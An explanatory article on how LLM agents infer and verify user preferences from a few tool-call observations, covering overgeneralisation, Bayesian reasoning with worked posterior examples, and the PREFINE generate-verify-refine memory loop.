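# How LLM agents can check the preferences they infer from a few observations

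## What is an inferred preference, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An inferred preference is a conclusion about what someone tends to want, drawn from their past choices without their ever having stated it. A waiter who brings a regular customer the usual coffee is acting on one, and so are many LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent connects such a model to outside software, so that it can search for flights, reserve a table or turn on the heating as well as write text. An agent that acts for a particular person does better if it knows what that person likes. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent has to work out from behaviour. Explicit statements are informative,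 but users make few of them, so the agent has to guess the rest, often from a handful of choices.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user types "Book a flight for my trip". The agent makes bookings through a tool, which is a function in another program that the agent runs by giving its name and filling in its parameters. This instruction is a tool call, and each value in it is an argument. In the call `GetFlights(flight_class="Economy")`, "Economy" is the argument for the fare class. The agent can get the origin, destination and date from the conversation, or ask for them. The fare class is harder because the user has never named one, in this conversation or any earlier one. The agent could ask about that too, and probably should for a single expensive booking. But an assistant that asks about every blank field saves its user very little work.

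The agent has a record of earlier sessions. A session is one conversation and the tool calls the agent made during it. Memory is whatever the agent carries from one session into the next, either the raw transcripts or notes it wrote for itself.

An agent has to infer a preference when the user's record contains no statement of it. The agent works from observations, each of which is one recorded choice of the user, such as a tool call with its arguments, a text they wrote or an edit they made. These choices may reflect a latent preference, which is a lasting tendency that the user never states. A preference hypothesis is the agent's attempt to describe that tendency in plain language. If the user once wrote "always put me in economy", the agent doesn't need to infer the preference and only has to search the record for that sentence. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized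 Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that most earlier work on the problem comes down to this kind of search. Benchmarks made the search harder by phrasing the preference indirectly or by having the user change it later, but the text still contained it.

Yoon and colleagues write the task as two steps. Let $S$ stand for the past sessions, $A$ for the tool calls in them, $q$ for the new request and $F$ for the available functions with their parameters. Then

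$$\hat{p} = \psi(S, A), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \, \pi(a \mid q, \hat{p}, F).$$

The function $\psi$ turns the record into an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the preference. The function $\pi$ rates every call that the tools allow, given the request and the estimate, and the agent makes the call with the highest rating. An LLM computes both functions. Because the two steps are separate, a wrong booking can come from a wrong estimate or from a correct estimate that the agent applied badly.

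An agent can infer only some arguments this way. A price range, fare class or energy-saving mode specifies how the user wants something done, which can reflect the user's habits. A destination or date specifies what the user wants done and changes with each request, so the fact that someone flew to Lisbon in March is no reason to send them there in June. Yoon and colleagues therefore consider only preferences that appear in the arguments of several functions, vary between users (otherwise a default would do) and persist across a user's sessions.

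### Five guesses from three choices

In their standard example, a user has rented a compact car, picked a cheap restaurant and visited a free attraction. These choices are calls to three functions with no parameter in common, and the user gave no reasons for any of them. The user then asks for a flight, and the agent has to decide what to believe about this person.

The agent might conclude that the user "prefers compact cars". This hypothesis is over-specific because it restates an observed detail as the preference. It could be true, but the agent can't use it to choose a fare class. Yoon and colleagues use this example to show what a check should stop. In their method, PREFINE, one prompt proposes a hypothesis and another tests it against the record. The candidate that passes is "prefers budget-friendly options", which implies an economy ticket.

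At the other extreme, the agent might conclude that the user "wants the cheapest of everything in life". This hypothesis is over-broad because it covers kinds of decision on which the three purchases have no bearing, such as choosing a surgeon. Commercial products make this kind of mistake too. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google white paper on a feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's mail and photos, gives the example of a person who likes coffee shops, asks for a plan for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops.

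An agent can be right to apply a preference from one domain in another. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, defines "cross-domain leakage" as the inappropriate influence of a memory from one domain on an answer in another, when the memory is irrelevant to the question. Relevant carry-over does not count as leakage. This exemption is needed because the flight request calls for applying thrift about restaurants to air fares, which also crosses domains.

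"Is a student" fails for a different reason. It is unsupported, meaning that the record doesn't contain adequate evidence for it, however broad or narrow it is. A student might make these three choices, but so might a pensioner or somebody saving for a house. Later events can also invalidate evidence. Venkatachary reports that Gemini tends to treat a record of a transaction as a completed action, so it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.

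"Prefers budget options when travelling" is the plausible candidate. It applies to the fare class, fits all three observations, and stays close to the kind of spending observed. But it assumes that the arguments are signs of thrift, and a person may take a compact car because parking is difficult. Yoon and colleagues tested how widely people share such readings by having 19 annotators sort 27 argument values, including a cheap price range and free entry, into low cost, high cost or neither. The annotators agreed with the benchmark's assignments 89.7% of the time. This is good evidence for the reading in general, but it cannot rule out that a given user chose a compact car because of parking.

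The agent might also form no hypothesis and leave the fare class blank or use a default. This is under-generalisation if the observations support carrying a preference over to the new decision. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested for this by giving models conversations that contained one preference, then asking about a different one that a reader could infer because both had the same underlying reason. Models did worse on these questions than on questions about the original preference. For several models, but not all, a reminder in the prompt raised scores on the inferred preferences above scores on the original ones without a reminder. The comparison is uneven because only the inferred-preference scores were obtained with the reminder, but it suggests that some of these models could make the inference and had not attempted it.

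Sometimes an agent is right to leave a field blank. In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, some requests come with a history that establishes no relevant preference. For these requests, the correct call omits the argument, and the scoring penalises an agent that fills it in.

### Occasions and kinds of decision

Calling "prefers compact cars" too specific seems odd, because it also looks like an overgeneralisation, which means projecting observed choices further than they support. It takes a single rental and predicts a compact car for every later one, including a holiday with three children and a dog.

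A hypothesis about a preference applies to a range of occasions, meaning the later times when the same decision comes up again, and to a range of kinds of decision, such as cars, meals, hotels and fares. "Prefers compact cars" covers all occasions but only one kind of decision.

A piece of notation makes this exact. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, write $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the preference learned from a history $H$ is warranted, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ for the situations that a memory $m$ covers as worded. The memory overgeneralises if

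$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if it covers at least one situation that the history does not warrant. Nothing in this definition stops the opposite difference, $\mathrm{sc}(H) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(m)$, from containing something as well. Treat a situation as a pair of an occasion and a kind of decision, and suppose that the user made all three choices while travelling alone, so that the record warrants thrift in travel spending on solo trips. The car for the family holiday then falls inside "prefers compact cars" and outside what the record warrants. The economy ticket for the next solo trip falls inside what the record warrants and outside "prefers compact cars". Each set has members that the other lacks, and the paradox disappears.

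Telling a model to "be more general" may therefore correct which kinds of decision the hypothesis covers but leave the range of occasions it covers just as wrong, or make it worse. In this example, repairing the hypothesis means widening it from cars to travel spending and narrowing it from all trips to solo ones.

It is easy to get an agent to apply a preference on more occasions than the user meant. In scripted sessions, Liang and colleagues had users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding task, and then let the agent write a note for later sessions. For each of the five models compared, most of the notes turned the one-time request into a standing rule. Even when a note keeps the original limits, the agent may read a wider rule into it during a later task. Liang and colleagues call this read-time overgeneralisation, and they call the error of writing too broad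 a note write-time overgeneralisation. The coffee-shop itinerary could be a read-time case, since "likes coffee shops" may have been true of that user. If so, checking the wording of the hypothesis before storing it would not have caught the error.

One remedy for the write-time error is to record the limits of each preference explicitly. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user with a field for its scope, so that a request for oat milk can be limited to one delivery. This works only if the agent can judge the scope from the record, whereas Liang and colleagues know $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ because they wrote the scripts.

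Yoon and colleagues impose a condition for each of the two directions. A preference must appear in several functions, which concerns kinds of decision, and persist across sessions, which concerns occasions. Because all the preferences in their benchmark persist, high scores are mainly evidence that a method generalises well over kinds of decision, and much weaker evidence that it can tell a habit from a one-off.

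### A gift, and a choice with no alternative

A gift for a friend, as Lu and colleagues remark, reveals little about the giver's own taste. Venkatachary lists the resulting error among the known faults of Gemini. From a receipt for concert tickets, the model may conclude that the user enjoys heavy metal and suggest concerts nearby, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. This mistake seems to concern whose preference it is, but it fits the division into occasions and kinds of decision if we count the person one is choosing for as part of the kind of decision. The tickets then give some support to a projection over occasions (the brother may well like the same music next year) and almost none to a projection from one kind of decision to another (from presents for the brother to evenings out for the user). *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which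 an agent takes a memory that is valid for the user and wrongly applies it to other people or to a shared decision. For example, someone who eats cheaply alone may not want the cheapest restaurant for a dinner with six colleagues.

*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user who appears in hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The model may infer that the user loves golf, although the user goes only for their son's sake. It could safely predict that the user will be at the golf course again soon, but "would enjoy a golfing holiday" would be a bad prediction. Hundreds of observations of one kind don't establish the reason behind them, and that reason determines which other choices the preference extends to.

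Now suppose that the rental firm had a single car left, and it was a compact. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, work with a standard model in which a choice is evidence only relative to the options that were open. Simplified a little, the probability that a person with preferences $\theta$ picks option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))},$$

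where $r_\theta(c)$ is the value of the option to that person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. If $C$ has only one member, the numerator equals the denominator and the probability is 1 whatever the person likes. By Bayes' rule the observer's beliefs then stay where they were. The rental supports no projection at all, over occasions or over kinds of decision, and "prefers compact cars" has turned from an over-specific hypothesis into an unsupported one without a change to its wording.

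Real customers can usually leave without buying, so even a choice made when only one product is available gives a little evidence about their preferences. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) applies a model to shops in which every product has a weight, leaving without a purchase has weight 1, and the probability of choosing a product is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options, including leaving. In an invented example, a lover of small cars gives a compact weight 4 and a full-size car weight 1, while a lover of large cars gives them weights 4 and 16. If both cars are available, the lover of small cars rents the compact with probability 4/6 and the lover of large cars with probability 4/21, so seeing a compact rented favours the small-car hypothesis by 3.5 to 1. If only the compact is left, both rent it with probability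 4/5, so the observation favours neither hypothesis and shows only that the user would rather have a small car than none.

*Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* (2015) points out that retailers who count sales as demand underestimate demand for items that sold out and overestimate demand for their substitutes. The same kind of error can occur when nothing has sold out. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who notices only the flashier, more expensive of two packets of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and for paying more. In their small grid-world simulations, a wrong assumption about the options often left the robot's behaviour no worse, but in the most extreme case it led the robot towards the opposite of the true preference.

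An agent that relies only on tool calls cannot tell whether a choice was limited by what was available or made for someone else. In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the car rental function has parameters for the car type, the pick-up city and location, the pick-up date and time, and the drop-off date, but none for which other cars were available or whose trip it was. That information, if recorded at all, is in the conversation around the call.

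## Why do a few observations not settle how general a preference is?

A short record of choices almost always fits several preference hypotheses of different breadth, and looking for contradictions won't reduce them to one. This problem, called underdetermination, arises whenever someone learns a general idea from examples, and psychologists have studied it closely in children learning words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a child who hears an adult say "dog" while a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, mammals, animals, spotted things, running things or just Max. The child can discard some of these meanings by assuming that nouns name natural kinds, but Dalmatians, dogs, mammals and animals remain. Each of these categories contains the one before it, so every further Dalmatian will fit all four.

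"Prefers compact cars" and "prefers budget options" overlap in the same way, because a budget-minded user also rents compacts. An agent that only checked whether a hypothesis contradicts the record would have to accept both.

Yet two-year-olds learn words from a handful of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that learners give each hypothesis a probability instead of only ruling hypotheses in or out. Bayes' rule specifies how these probabilities should change. If $X$ is the evidence and $h$ a hypothesis, then

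$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(X \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, and the sum in the denominator makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1. Two hypotheses can fit the evidence and have different likelihoods.

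### The size principle

Suppose that the adult picks examples at random from the things the word names. If the word covers $|h|$ things, each has a probability of $1/|h|$ of being the example, and $n$ independent examples that all fall under the word have the likelihood

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

When a narrow and a broad hypothesis both fit the examples, each example supports the narrow one more strongly. Suppose a town has 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians. If someone uses a new word for one Dalmatian, that favours the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 10 to 1. Three Dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1, because three in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word meant all dogs. Researchers call this the size principle, and it agrees with how people generalise. In an example from Perfors (2014), a learner who sees one Dalmatian and hears the word "Dalmatian" can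 hardly know whether it also applies to schnauzers or the neighbour's cat, but after three such examples most people conclude that it doesn't apply to other dogs.

This argument depends on how the examples were chosen. If the child had picked out three Dalmatians herself and asked whether each was a dog, the answer "yes" would have had probability 1 under both meanings, so it would not have favored the narrower one. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that any theory of word learning has to explain this sensitivity to how examples are chosen.

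The size principle applies only partly to preferences. A user's taste affects which car they rent, but they rent one because they have to get somewhere. The principle therefore helps narrow down which options a user prefers within a decision, but not the range of decisions the preference covers. Someone who prefers compact and mid-size cars equally is half as likely to rent a compact as someone who prefers only compacts, so one compact rental favours the narrower hypothesis by 2 to 1, and three favour it by 8 to 1. But three car rentals in a row don't count against a broader preference for budget options, since the user needed three cars whatever their taste.

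### Three hypotheses about one user

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works for the user who chose the compact car, the cheap restaurant and the free attraction. Suppose the agent considers three hypotheses: the user has no relevant preference (prior 0.6), prefers compact cars (0.2) or prefers budget options (0.2). Where a preference applies, the user picks the matching option with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of the remaining options at random. Where no preference applies, the user picks at random from all 4 car types, 3 restaurant price levels or 2 kinds of attraction (free and paid).

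After one compact car rental, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 for no preference and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for each of the two possible preferences. Dividing by the total of 0.47 gives posteriors of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34. The rental has roughly halved the probability of no preference, but the agent still has no reason to favour one preference over the other.

After all three choices the products are

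$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no preference:}\quad & 0.6 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = 0.025,\\
\text{compact cars:}\quad & 0.2 \times 0.8 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.027,\\
\text{budget options:}\quad & 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.102.
\end{aligned}$$

The posteriors are now 0.16, 0.17 and 0.66. "Budget options" has the highest because it predicted the restaurant and the attraction, which were due to chance under the other two hypotheses.

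Suppose the record holds three compact cars instead. Both preferences gave each rental a probability of 0.8, so they end with equal probabilities of 0.48, and the probability of no preference falls to 0.04. The two preferences would still be equally probable after a hundred rentals. The agent would be almost certain that the user prefers something but would know nothing more about how far the preference extends. It would learn much more about that from one dinner, as the last two rows of the table show.

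| Record | No preference | Compact cars | Budget options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One compact car | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Compact car, cheap restaurant, free attraction | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Three compact cars | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Three compact cars, then a cheap restaurant | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Three compact cars, then an expensive restaurant | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

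(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1.)

When it books the flight, the agent can average the predictions of all three hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, instead of choosing one hypothesis. If there are four fare classes, the probability that the user wants economy is 0.36 before any observation, 0.51 after three compact cars and 0.62 after the three varied choices. If the agent instead writes "prefers budget options" into its memory as a plain fact, it loses the remaining uncertainty and will later act as though the probability were 0.8.

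### What a verifier should look for

Many agents have a verifier, a step that accepts or rejects a hypothesis before the agent stores it. The calculation is a reason for a verifier to count kinds of decision as well as choices. Ten rentals are good evidence that a preference exists, but they are no evidence that it covers restaurants. The same applies to occasions. If all three choices come from solo trips, the agent can't use them to tell "prefers budget options" from "prefers budget options when travelling alone", however many kinds of spending they include.

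A verifier also needs to know what the user could have chosen instead. If the compact was the last car on the lot, the rental is no evidence of a preference, and only the restaurant and the attraction count. The posterior of "budget options" then falls from 0.66 to 0.49, and that of no preference rises from 0.16 to 0.38. When the user did have alternatives, the strength of the evidence depends on how many there were. Choosing a compact from four car types favours a matching preference over none by 3.2 to 1, but choosing a free attraction over a paid one favours it by only 1.6 to 1. An agent that stored its search results along with the final booking would know what the alternatives were.

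The "no preference" hypothesis is easy to leave out by accident. A prompt that asks a model to name the preference behind three choices assumes that there is one. Without that hypothesis, the posterior of "budget options" after the three varied choices would be 0.79 instead of 0.66. The prior of no preference matters too, and 0.6 may be too low. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with 20 to 30 criteria on which users might differ, and each user cares about only two to four of them. If we raise the prior of no preference to 0.9 and split the rest evenly, the posterior after the same three choices is 0.37 for "budget options" and 0.54 for no preference. The users in that work are simulated, and Bose and colleagues removed the most common criteria from the data, so we can't use the proportion as an estimate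 for real travellers. But it shows that an agent with a long list of possible preferences should expect most of them to be irrelevant to any one person.

Pep gets its prior from other users. It learns from their complete profiles how preferences go together, includes indifference among the possible values, and updates by Bayes' rule for each new user. Data about other people can therefore answer part of the question of how general a preference is. For example, whether thrift in cars predicts thrift in restaurants depends on how often the two occur together, which an agent can't work out from one user's three choices. How high a posterior the agent should require before acting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

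### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that each choice reflects the user's own taste. If there is an even chance that the car was for someone else whose tastes the agent doesn't know, the probability of a compact under either preference falls from 0.8 to 0.525. The rental then favours a preference over none by 2.1 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1. An agent can make the same correction when the record suggests that the options were limited.

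Changing tastes are harder to handle, because multiplying likelihoods ignores the order of the choices. If a user rents three compacts and then, after the birth of a child, three large cars, the calculation gives the hypothesis of no preference a posterior of 0.71, the same as if the user had alternated between the two. A person reading the record would see that the preference had changed. To reach that conclusion, the agent would need a hypothesis in which preferences can change, or a rule that gives old choices less weight.

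Multiplying the likelihoods also treats the choices as independent. If an employer's travel policy dictated all three rentals, they are one piece of evidence about the policy, and counting them as three exaggerates what the agent knows. The posterior also compares only the hypotheses on the list. A value of 0.66 for "budget options" doesn't account for the possibility that the user finds parking difficult, because that hypothesis wasn't on the list.

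### How language models compare with the Bayesian standard

LLM agents don't usually carry out this calculation. They read the record and write an answer, which may not agree with Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with a flight booking task small enough to solve exactly. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and chose the flight with the highest weighted sum. That makes 5⁴ = 625 possible users, but Qiu and colleagues excluded the one whose weights were all 0.

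For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built a Bayesian Assistant that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each round, it discards those who would have chosen a different flight and bases its recommendation on the average weights of those who remain. The researchers tested the models and the Bayesian Assistant on 100 new sets of flights after each round, but scored the human participants on their recommendations during the rounds. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

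| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |

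Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round. In follow-up tests, Gemma did not improve meaningfully when it was prompted to reason step by step or when it was given 30 rounds instead of five. Part of the problem was applying preferences rather than inferring them. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in words, its direct recommendations barely improved.

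The last two rows of the table come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. In Qiu and colleagues' "Bayesian teaching", the examples are conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations, including wrong ones. This worked better than training on the correct answers. Errors alone don't explain the improvement, because a version trained on correct answers with 40% random errors hardly beat the original model. The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes are reasonable guesses given the evidence so far, and a model seems to learn from them how much to conclude from that evidence.

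Models trained only on flights also became more accurate on new tasks, by about 29 percentage points on hotels and 19 on a shopping task with real products. But they transferred a skill rather than a user's preference. Each user chose within a single domain, so no model had to decide whether a taste for cheap flights extends to hotels. The study also included no completely indifferent user, so it can't show whether a model would notice that there was nothing to infer.

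Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 in the compact car calculation leaves "budget options" at 0.49 instead of 0.66 after the three varied choices. The 0.6 and 0.8 figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.8 may well overstate how consistent users are.

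From the first round, the untrained models did much better with these participants than with simulated users, but they didn't improve afterwards. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to good priors, since most people do want cheaper flights. According to Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, the untrained models often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest option. So if a model answers "prefers budget options" for the user with the compact car, it may have correctly inferred this from the record, or it may have given the answer it would give for anyone. Testing it on a user who chose a luxury car and an expensive restaurant would help to tell which.

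*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the main comparison, measuring how often each version of Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant. The version with Bayesian teaching did so 84% of the time and the version trained on correct answers 69%, while the untrained model stayed near chance. The study reuses the original models and task and shares two authors with the first study, so it is not an independent replication. Its main contribution was to decode each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activations and pass that estimate to the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. This showed that the model with Bayesian teaching was already choosing about as well as its estimate allowed, while the one trained on correct answers contained information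 about the user that it did not use in its recommendations.

Newer models may not need this training to get the arithmetic right. Qiu and colleagues left open whether their results apply to models trained to reason at length before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested such models on the game of 20 Questions and on classifying invented proteins. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but with it they computed exact posteriors where a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no formula. However, in *BayesBench* (2026), an evaluation of seven open-weight models over several turns, larger models sometimes made more extreme predictions about a coin than the evidence justified. Models that took part in a simulated conversation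 also judged more in the user's favour than models that only observed the same evidence.

With correct arithmetic, an agent still has to choose its hypotheses and estimate probabilities, which is harder. In the protein task, Filbry and colleagues fixed the prior and determined how probable each measurement was for each class of protein. A user's record contains no such numbers, so the agent has to decide which hypotheses to consider, how common each preference is and how reliably people act on it. Changing any of these can make "budget options" an unlikely explanation instead of a likely one.

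## How does a generate, verify and refine loop build up a preference?

PREFINE, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, keeps a short text about the user as its memory instead of computing probabilities. This memory serves as the estimate $\hat{p}$ in their two-step formula, and PREFINE either keeps it or replaces it after every session. When the user makes a new request, the model that chooses the tool call reads the memory instead of the whole record. The method consists of prompts, so no model needs further training. Separate prompts make a language model act as the generator, which proposes a hypothesis, the verifier, which accepts or rejects it, and the refiner, which revises a rejected hypothesis. In the main experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, builds the memory, and other models, including the much larger GPT-5, use it.

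### One session, step by step

After a session ends, the generator receives the current memory, the session itself and the tool calls in it, and writes a candidate hypothesis. The verifier compares this candidate with the whole record so far, including all the earlier sessions. If the verifier rejects it, the refiner uses the feedback to write a new version, and the verifier checks that one too. The loop allows up to five such revisions per session. As pseudocode:

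```
memory = empty
record = empty

after each session:
    add the session and its tool calls to record
    candidate = generator(memory, session, tool calls)
    accepted, feedback = verifier(candidate, record)
    revisions = 0

    while not accepted and revisions < 5:
        candidate = refiner(candidate, feedback)
        accepted, feedback = verifier(candidate, record)
        revisions = revisions + 1

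    if accepted:
        memory = candidate
    # otherwise the memory stays as it was
```

The last line follows from Yoon and colleagues' statement that each accepted update overwrites the memory. If no candidate passes, the memory doesn't change. A new user's memory then stays empty, which is the right result if the user has no relevant preference. The loop can reach that result only by rejecting every candidate, since the generator always proposes some preference.

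A session without an accepted hypothesis is still useful because it stays in the record, which the verifier, but not the generator, reads again next time. Suppose the user with the compact car made the three choices in separate sessions. After the car rental, the generator proposes "prefers compact cars", and neither this nor any revision passes. After the next session, the generator is given only a cheap restaurant and an empty memory, so it can't connect the restaurant with the car. The verifier has both choices in its input. The refiner can propose a preference for budget options if the verifier's feedback mentions that the user also chose a small car, but has to guess the more general preference if the feedback is only "too specific".

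The memory can also carry the connection forward. If the verifier had accepted "may prefer budget options" after the first session, the generator would have had that hypothesis available when the restaurant came up. This is one reason to accept some hypotheses early and let later sessions correct them, but the agent may have to act on a hypothesis before it is corrected.

### What the verifier checks

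The verifier judges each candidate by four criteria, which Yoon and colleagues call evidence support, abstraction quality, actionability and temporal consistency.

Checking evidence support should filter out hypotheses that the calls don't support, such as "is a student". The verifier has to tolerate some counterexamples, though, because even a thrifty person sometimes rents a large car. Yoon and colleagues deliberately mixed sessions that express the opposite preference into their benchmark, requiring only that supporting calls outnumber conflicting ones. Of the resulting histories, 46.9% contain at least one conflicting call, and a verifier that tolerated no exceptions would reject correct hypotheses in all of these. But a verifier that only counts supporting calls will give too much weight to ten rentals made under an employer's travel policy, or to a compact that was the last car on the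 lot.

"Prefers compact cars" easily passes a test of evidence support because it does little more than repeat the evidence, so rejecting it takes a separate criterion, abstraction quality. This criterion could in principle also catch hypotheses that are too general, but Yoon and colleagues describe the loop as filtering out over-specific and weakly supported hypotheses, and don't mention over-broad ones. If abstraction quality doesn't catch those, "Wants the cheapest of everything in life" would have to fail on evidence support. It might not, because the car, the restaurant and the free attraction are all consistent with it. The verifier would have to detect that the record has no evidence about other kinds of choices, such as surgeons or wedding rings.

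Actionability concerns whether the hypothesis would help with later decisions. "Is a careful person" may be true of the user, but it doesn't determine a fare class. A useful hypothesis also shouldn't depend on the parameters of particular tools, because the agent may get new ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Yoon and colleagues applied finished memories to seven functions that hadn't appeared in any history, where thrift meant choosing a tent site at a campground or a standard ski pass instead of a VIP one. "Prefers compact cars" wouldn't help with either choice, but "prefers budget options" would. A hypothesis can still meet this criterion while settling many decisions wrongly. Actionability also tends to favour broader hypotheses, as abstraction quality does, because they settle more decisions.

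Checking temporal consistency should catch one-off choices and preferences the user has since abandoned. It can't do much in the first session because there are no other sessions to compare. Later, it may lead the verifier to reject a correct hypothesis that applies only on some occasions. For example, someone who travels cheaply alone and comfortably with their family will look inconsistent unless the hypothesis includes who is travelling. Yoon and colleagues' benchmark offers little evidence of how well the verifier detects a genuine change of taste, because its preferences persist by design and the conflicting sessions appear at random points in the history.

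Each accepted hypothesis replaces the entire memory, but none of the four criteria requires it to preserve what the old one contained. A single hypothesis can describe several preferences, and 35.7% of the benchmark's histories support between two and four. Suppose the memory contains "prefers budget options and usually travels alone", and in the next session the user repeatedly sets the heating to its energy-saving mode. "Prefers energy-saving settings" could satisfy all four criteria and erase both earlier preferences. The generator receives the old memory, so it can copy them into its proposal. But if it leaves them out, it can't recover them from old transcripts in the next session, because it doesn't receive those transcripts. A verifier could catch the omission by comparing the candidate with the current memory as well as with the record.

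### The difference from Self-Refine and Reflexion

The idea of a model improving its answer through written feedback predates PREFINE. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave one language model three prompts: one to write a first draft, one to criticise it and one to revise it. They used this, for instance, to make a chat reply more engaging or a program more efficient. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the procedure repeats until it reaches a fixed number of rounds or the output stops improving.

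In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had an agent attempt a task and receive a signal from its environment, such as success or failure. The agent turned this signal into a written summary, which it read before its next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment, this improved results by 22 percentage points over strong baselines in 12 rounds of learning. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also uses this method. An evaluator scores the agent's history after each action, and the agent writes a new plan if the score is zero. It keeps up to three of these plans and discards the oldest to make room.

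Yoon and colleagues acknowledge Reflexion and Self-Refine as models for their loop. They say the difference is that PREFINE's verifier compares a candidate with the record of the user's behaviour, while the older methods compare it with the outcome of a task. This description fits Reflexion well but Self-Refine only loosely, because in Self-Refine the model judges its draft without any outside facts or results to check it against.

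But these facts don't include the correct answer. A Reflexion agent that draws the wrong lesson from a failure may well fail again and receive another bad score, but PREFINE receives no score when it stores a wrong preference. The hypothesis stays until the user contradicts it and the verifier detects the contradiction, or until a later hypothesis replaces it. Passing the check means that a language model rated the hypothesis a good description of the past. This is much weaker than being correct, because several hypotheses of different breadth usually fit the same past.

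In everyday use, an agent may also count its own choices as evidence of the user's preferences. Suppose it books economy because its memory contains "prefers budget options", and the user doesn't care enough to object. The booking is then a tool call in the record, and at the next check the verifier may count it as further support for the hypothesis that caused it. This can't happen in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, because its histories come from existing collections of dialogues and were complete before any agent read them. A deployed agent could avoid the problem by marking which tool-call arguments the user chose and which it filled in itself.

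### From one film search to a rule about everything

Yoon and colleagues publish a trace of the loop over four sessions. In one session, which contains a single film search, the loop produces the candidate "prefers moderately rated movies". The verifier rejects it but then approves "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones", based on the same search.

The accepted sentence is broader because it replaces movies with options in general. It also replaces "prefers" with "accepts", a weaker claim that is easier to defend, since a person who looks for a moderately rated film has in some sense accepted a modest option. But the weaker verb hardly limits what an agent would do with the sentence. An agent choosing a hotel would still read "rather than top-tier ones" as a reason to avoid five stars.

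If both claims use the same verb, the general claim can't be more probable than the claim about films, because someone who accepts modest options in general also accepts modest films, but the reverse doesn't follow. If one search was too little evidence for a preference in films, it was also too little for one that also covers hotels, restaurants and flights. The verifier seems to have rejected the first candidate for being too specific, and the revision extended it from films to every kind of decision, which is more than the record supports.

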